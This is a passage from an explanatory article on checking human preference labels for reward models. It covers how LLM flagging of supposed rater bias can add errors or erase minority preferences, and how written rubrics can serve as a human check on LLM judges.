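| What the people had | Reward model's score afterwards |
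|---|---|
| The conversation and the two answers | 71.4 |
| Also an LLM's notes on the task and on what a good answer needs | 72.1 |
| Also search engines, LLM assistants and a strict procedure | 74.2 |

The first gain may be chance, since the three sets of data had already produced scores up to 0.6 points apart. The last gain is much larger, and a good part of it may come from checking answers against outside evidence. People had to use a search engine for factual claims and have an LLM run any code, so they often had more to go on than an LLM's opinion.

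In a related experiment, Liu and colleagues found that LLM checking alone raised the score by 0.1 points, while human checking raised it by 2.3. Showing the LLMs similar examples that people had already labelled increased the gain from LLM checking by 0.9 points. This is an inexpensive way to apply human judgement to more data, but people had used an LLM's notes to make those labels. If the notes overvalue detail, people may accept that standard and pass it back to the LLMs as a human preference.

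### When an LLM flags human bias

Nazir and Banerjee went further and had an LLM overwrite the scores it flagged as biased. Even a fairly accurate LLM can add more errors than it removes this way, because most labels are usually already correct. Suppose 100 of 1,000 human labels are wrong, and the LLM flags 80 of them along with 90 of the 900 correct ones. Replacing every flagged label removes 80 errors and adds 90, which leaves 110 wrong labels.

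When people are expressing a preference, a label that an LLM flags as biased may not be an error. If 30% of users prefer detailed answers and an LLM reverses half of their labels because it judges them biased, the split goes from 70–30 to 85–15. This exaggerates the majority's preference about as much as a majority vote among five raters does. The labels also agree with each other more, which can be mistaken for an improvement in their quality.

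Statistical corrections can also treat reasonable preferences as errors, in a way that is harder to notice. In one example, Pan and colleagues compare a reply that offers practical help with one that offers reassurance. They accept that both are reasonable, yet treat a rater who chooses reassurance as departing from a "true preference" for practical help. *Users as Annotators* (2025) infers how attentive users are from how often they prefer the more powerful of two models. Careless users choose more or less at random, but an attentive user who likes the weaker model's plainer style would look careless too. If an engineer then gave her labels less weight, the chatbot would learn less about a preference that few other users had expressed.

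*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three ways to regard a rater's label: as extension, evidence or authority. The last two matter most here. If a label is evidence about a fact, better evidence can overturn it, but if raters have the authority to decide how a chatbot should speak to them, an LLM's disagreement is no reason to change their labels.

A fair test of an LLM that flags bias would mix three kinds of human label: mistakes that an outside standard can confirm, correct judgements of fact, and preferences that people kept after learning the relevant facts. The experimenter would report how many of each kind the LLM flagged, with separate figures for different groups of raters. She would then return the flagged labels to the raters instead of replacing them, and would include some labels flagged at random. If raters changed their minds as often after a random flag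 as after a real one, they would be deferring to the LLM rather than correcting themselves.

### Written rules as a human check

People can also check an LLM judge before it labels anything, by writing a rubric of what it should look for. An engineer can ask the LLM whether each car stayed two seconds behind the vehicle in front and whether it braked sharply, rather than which car drove better. A driving instructor can object to a line in the rubric, and anyone with the recording can check the LLM's verdict on that line.

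*Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) used rubrics to compare records of AI agents at work. Three LLM judges scored each record from 1 to 5, and the researchers took the median. They kept a pair of records only if a separate LLM comparison confirmed which one was better. Two people then judged a sample of the pairs using the same rubrics. They agreed closely with each other, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) between 0.71 and 0.86. This suggests that the rubrics were clear, but it doesn't show how well the LLMs applied them.

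Evidence from specialist fields suggests that rubrics work best when each item requires little judgment. A small GPT model marked narrow medical items well, but GPT-4o marked legal exam answers badly even with the marking criteria. A rubric can also omit the point that matters, as the Thai bar exam's rubric did, and its writer's biases affect every verdict.

*PrivacyAlign* (2026) collects human judgements specific to each request. Annotators say which of two replies they prefer, whether each reply leaks sensitive information or omits something the task needs, and why. An LLM judge can use these annotations when it scores new replies to the same request, or it can train on them and then score replies to requests that nobody has annotated. The yes-or-no answers are probably more reliable than the explanations, because people in Wu's experiment readily explained choices they had never made.

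An engineer can test a rubric on the 400 pairs that both users and the LLM have judged. If the LLM overstates A by 8 points without the rubric and by 2 points with it, the rubric has removed most of the average bias on those pairs. She should then repeat the test on new pairs, because she may have written the rubric to fit the first 400.
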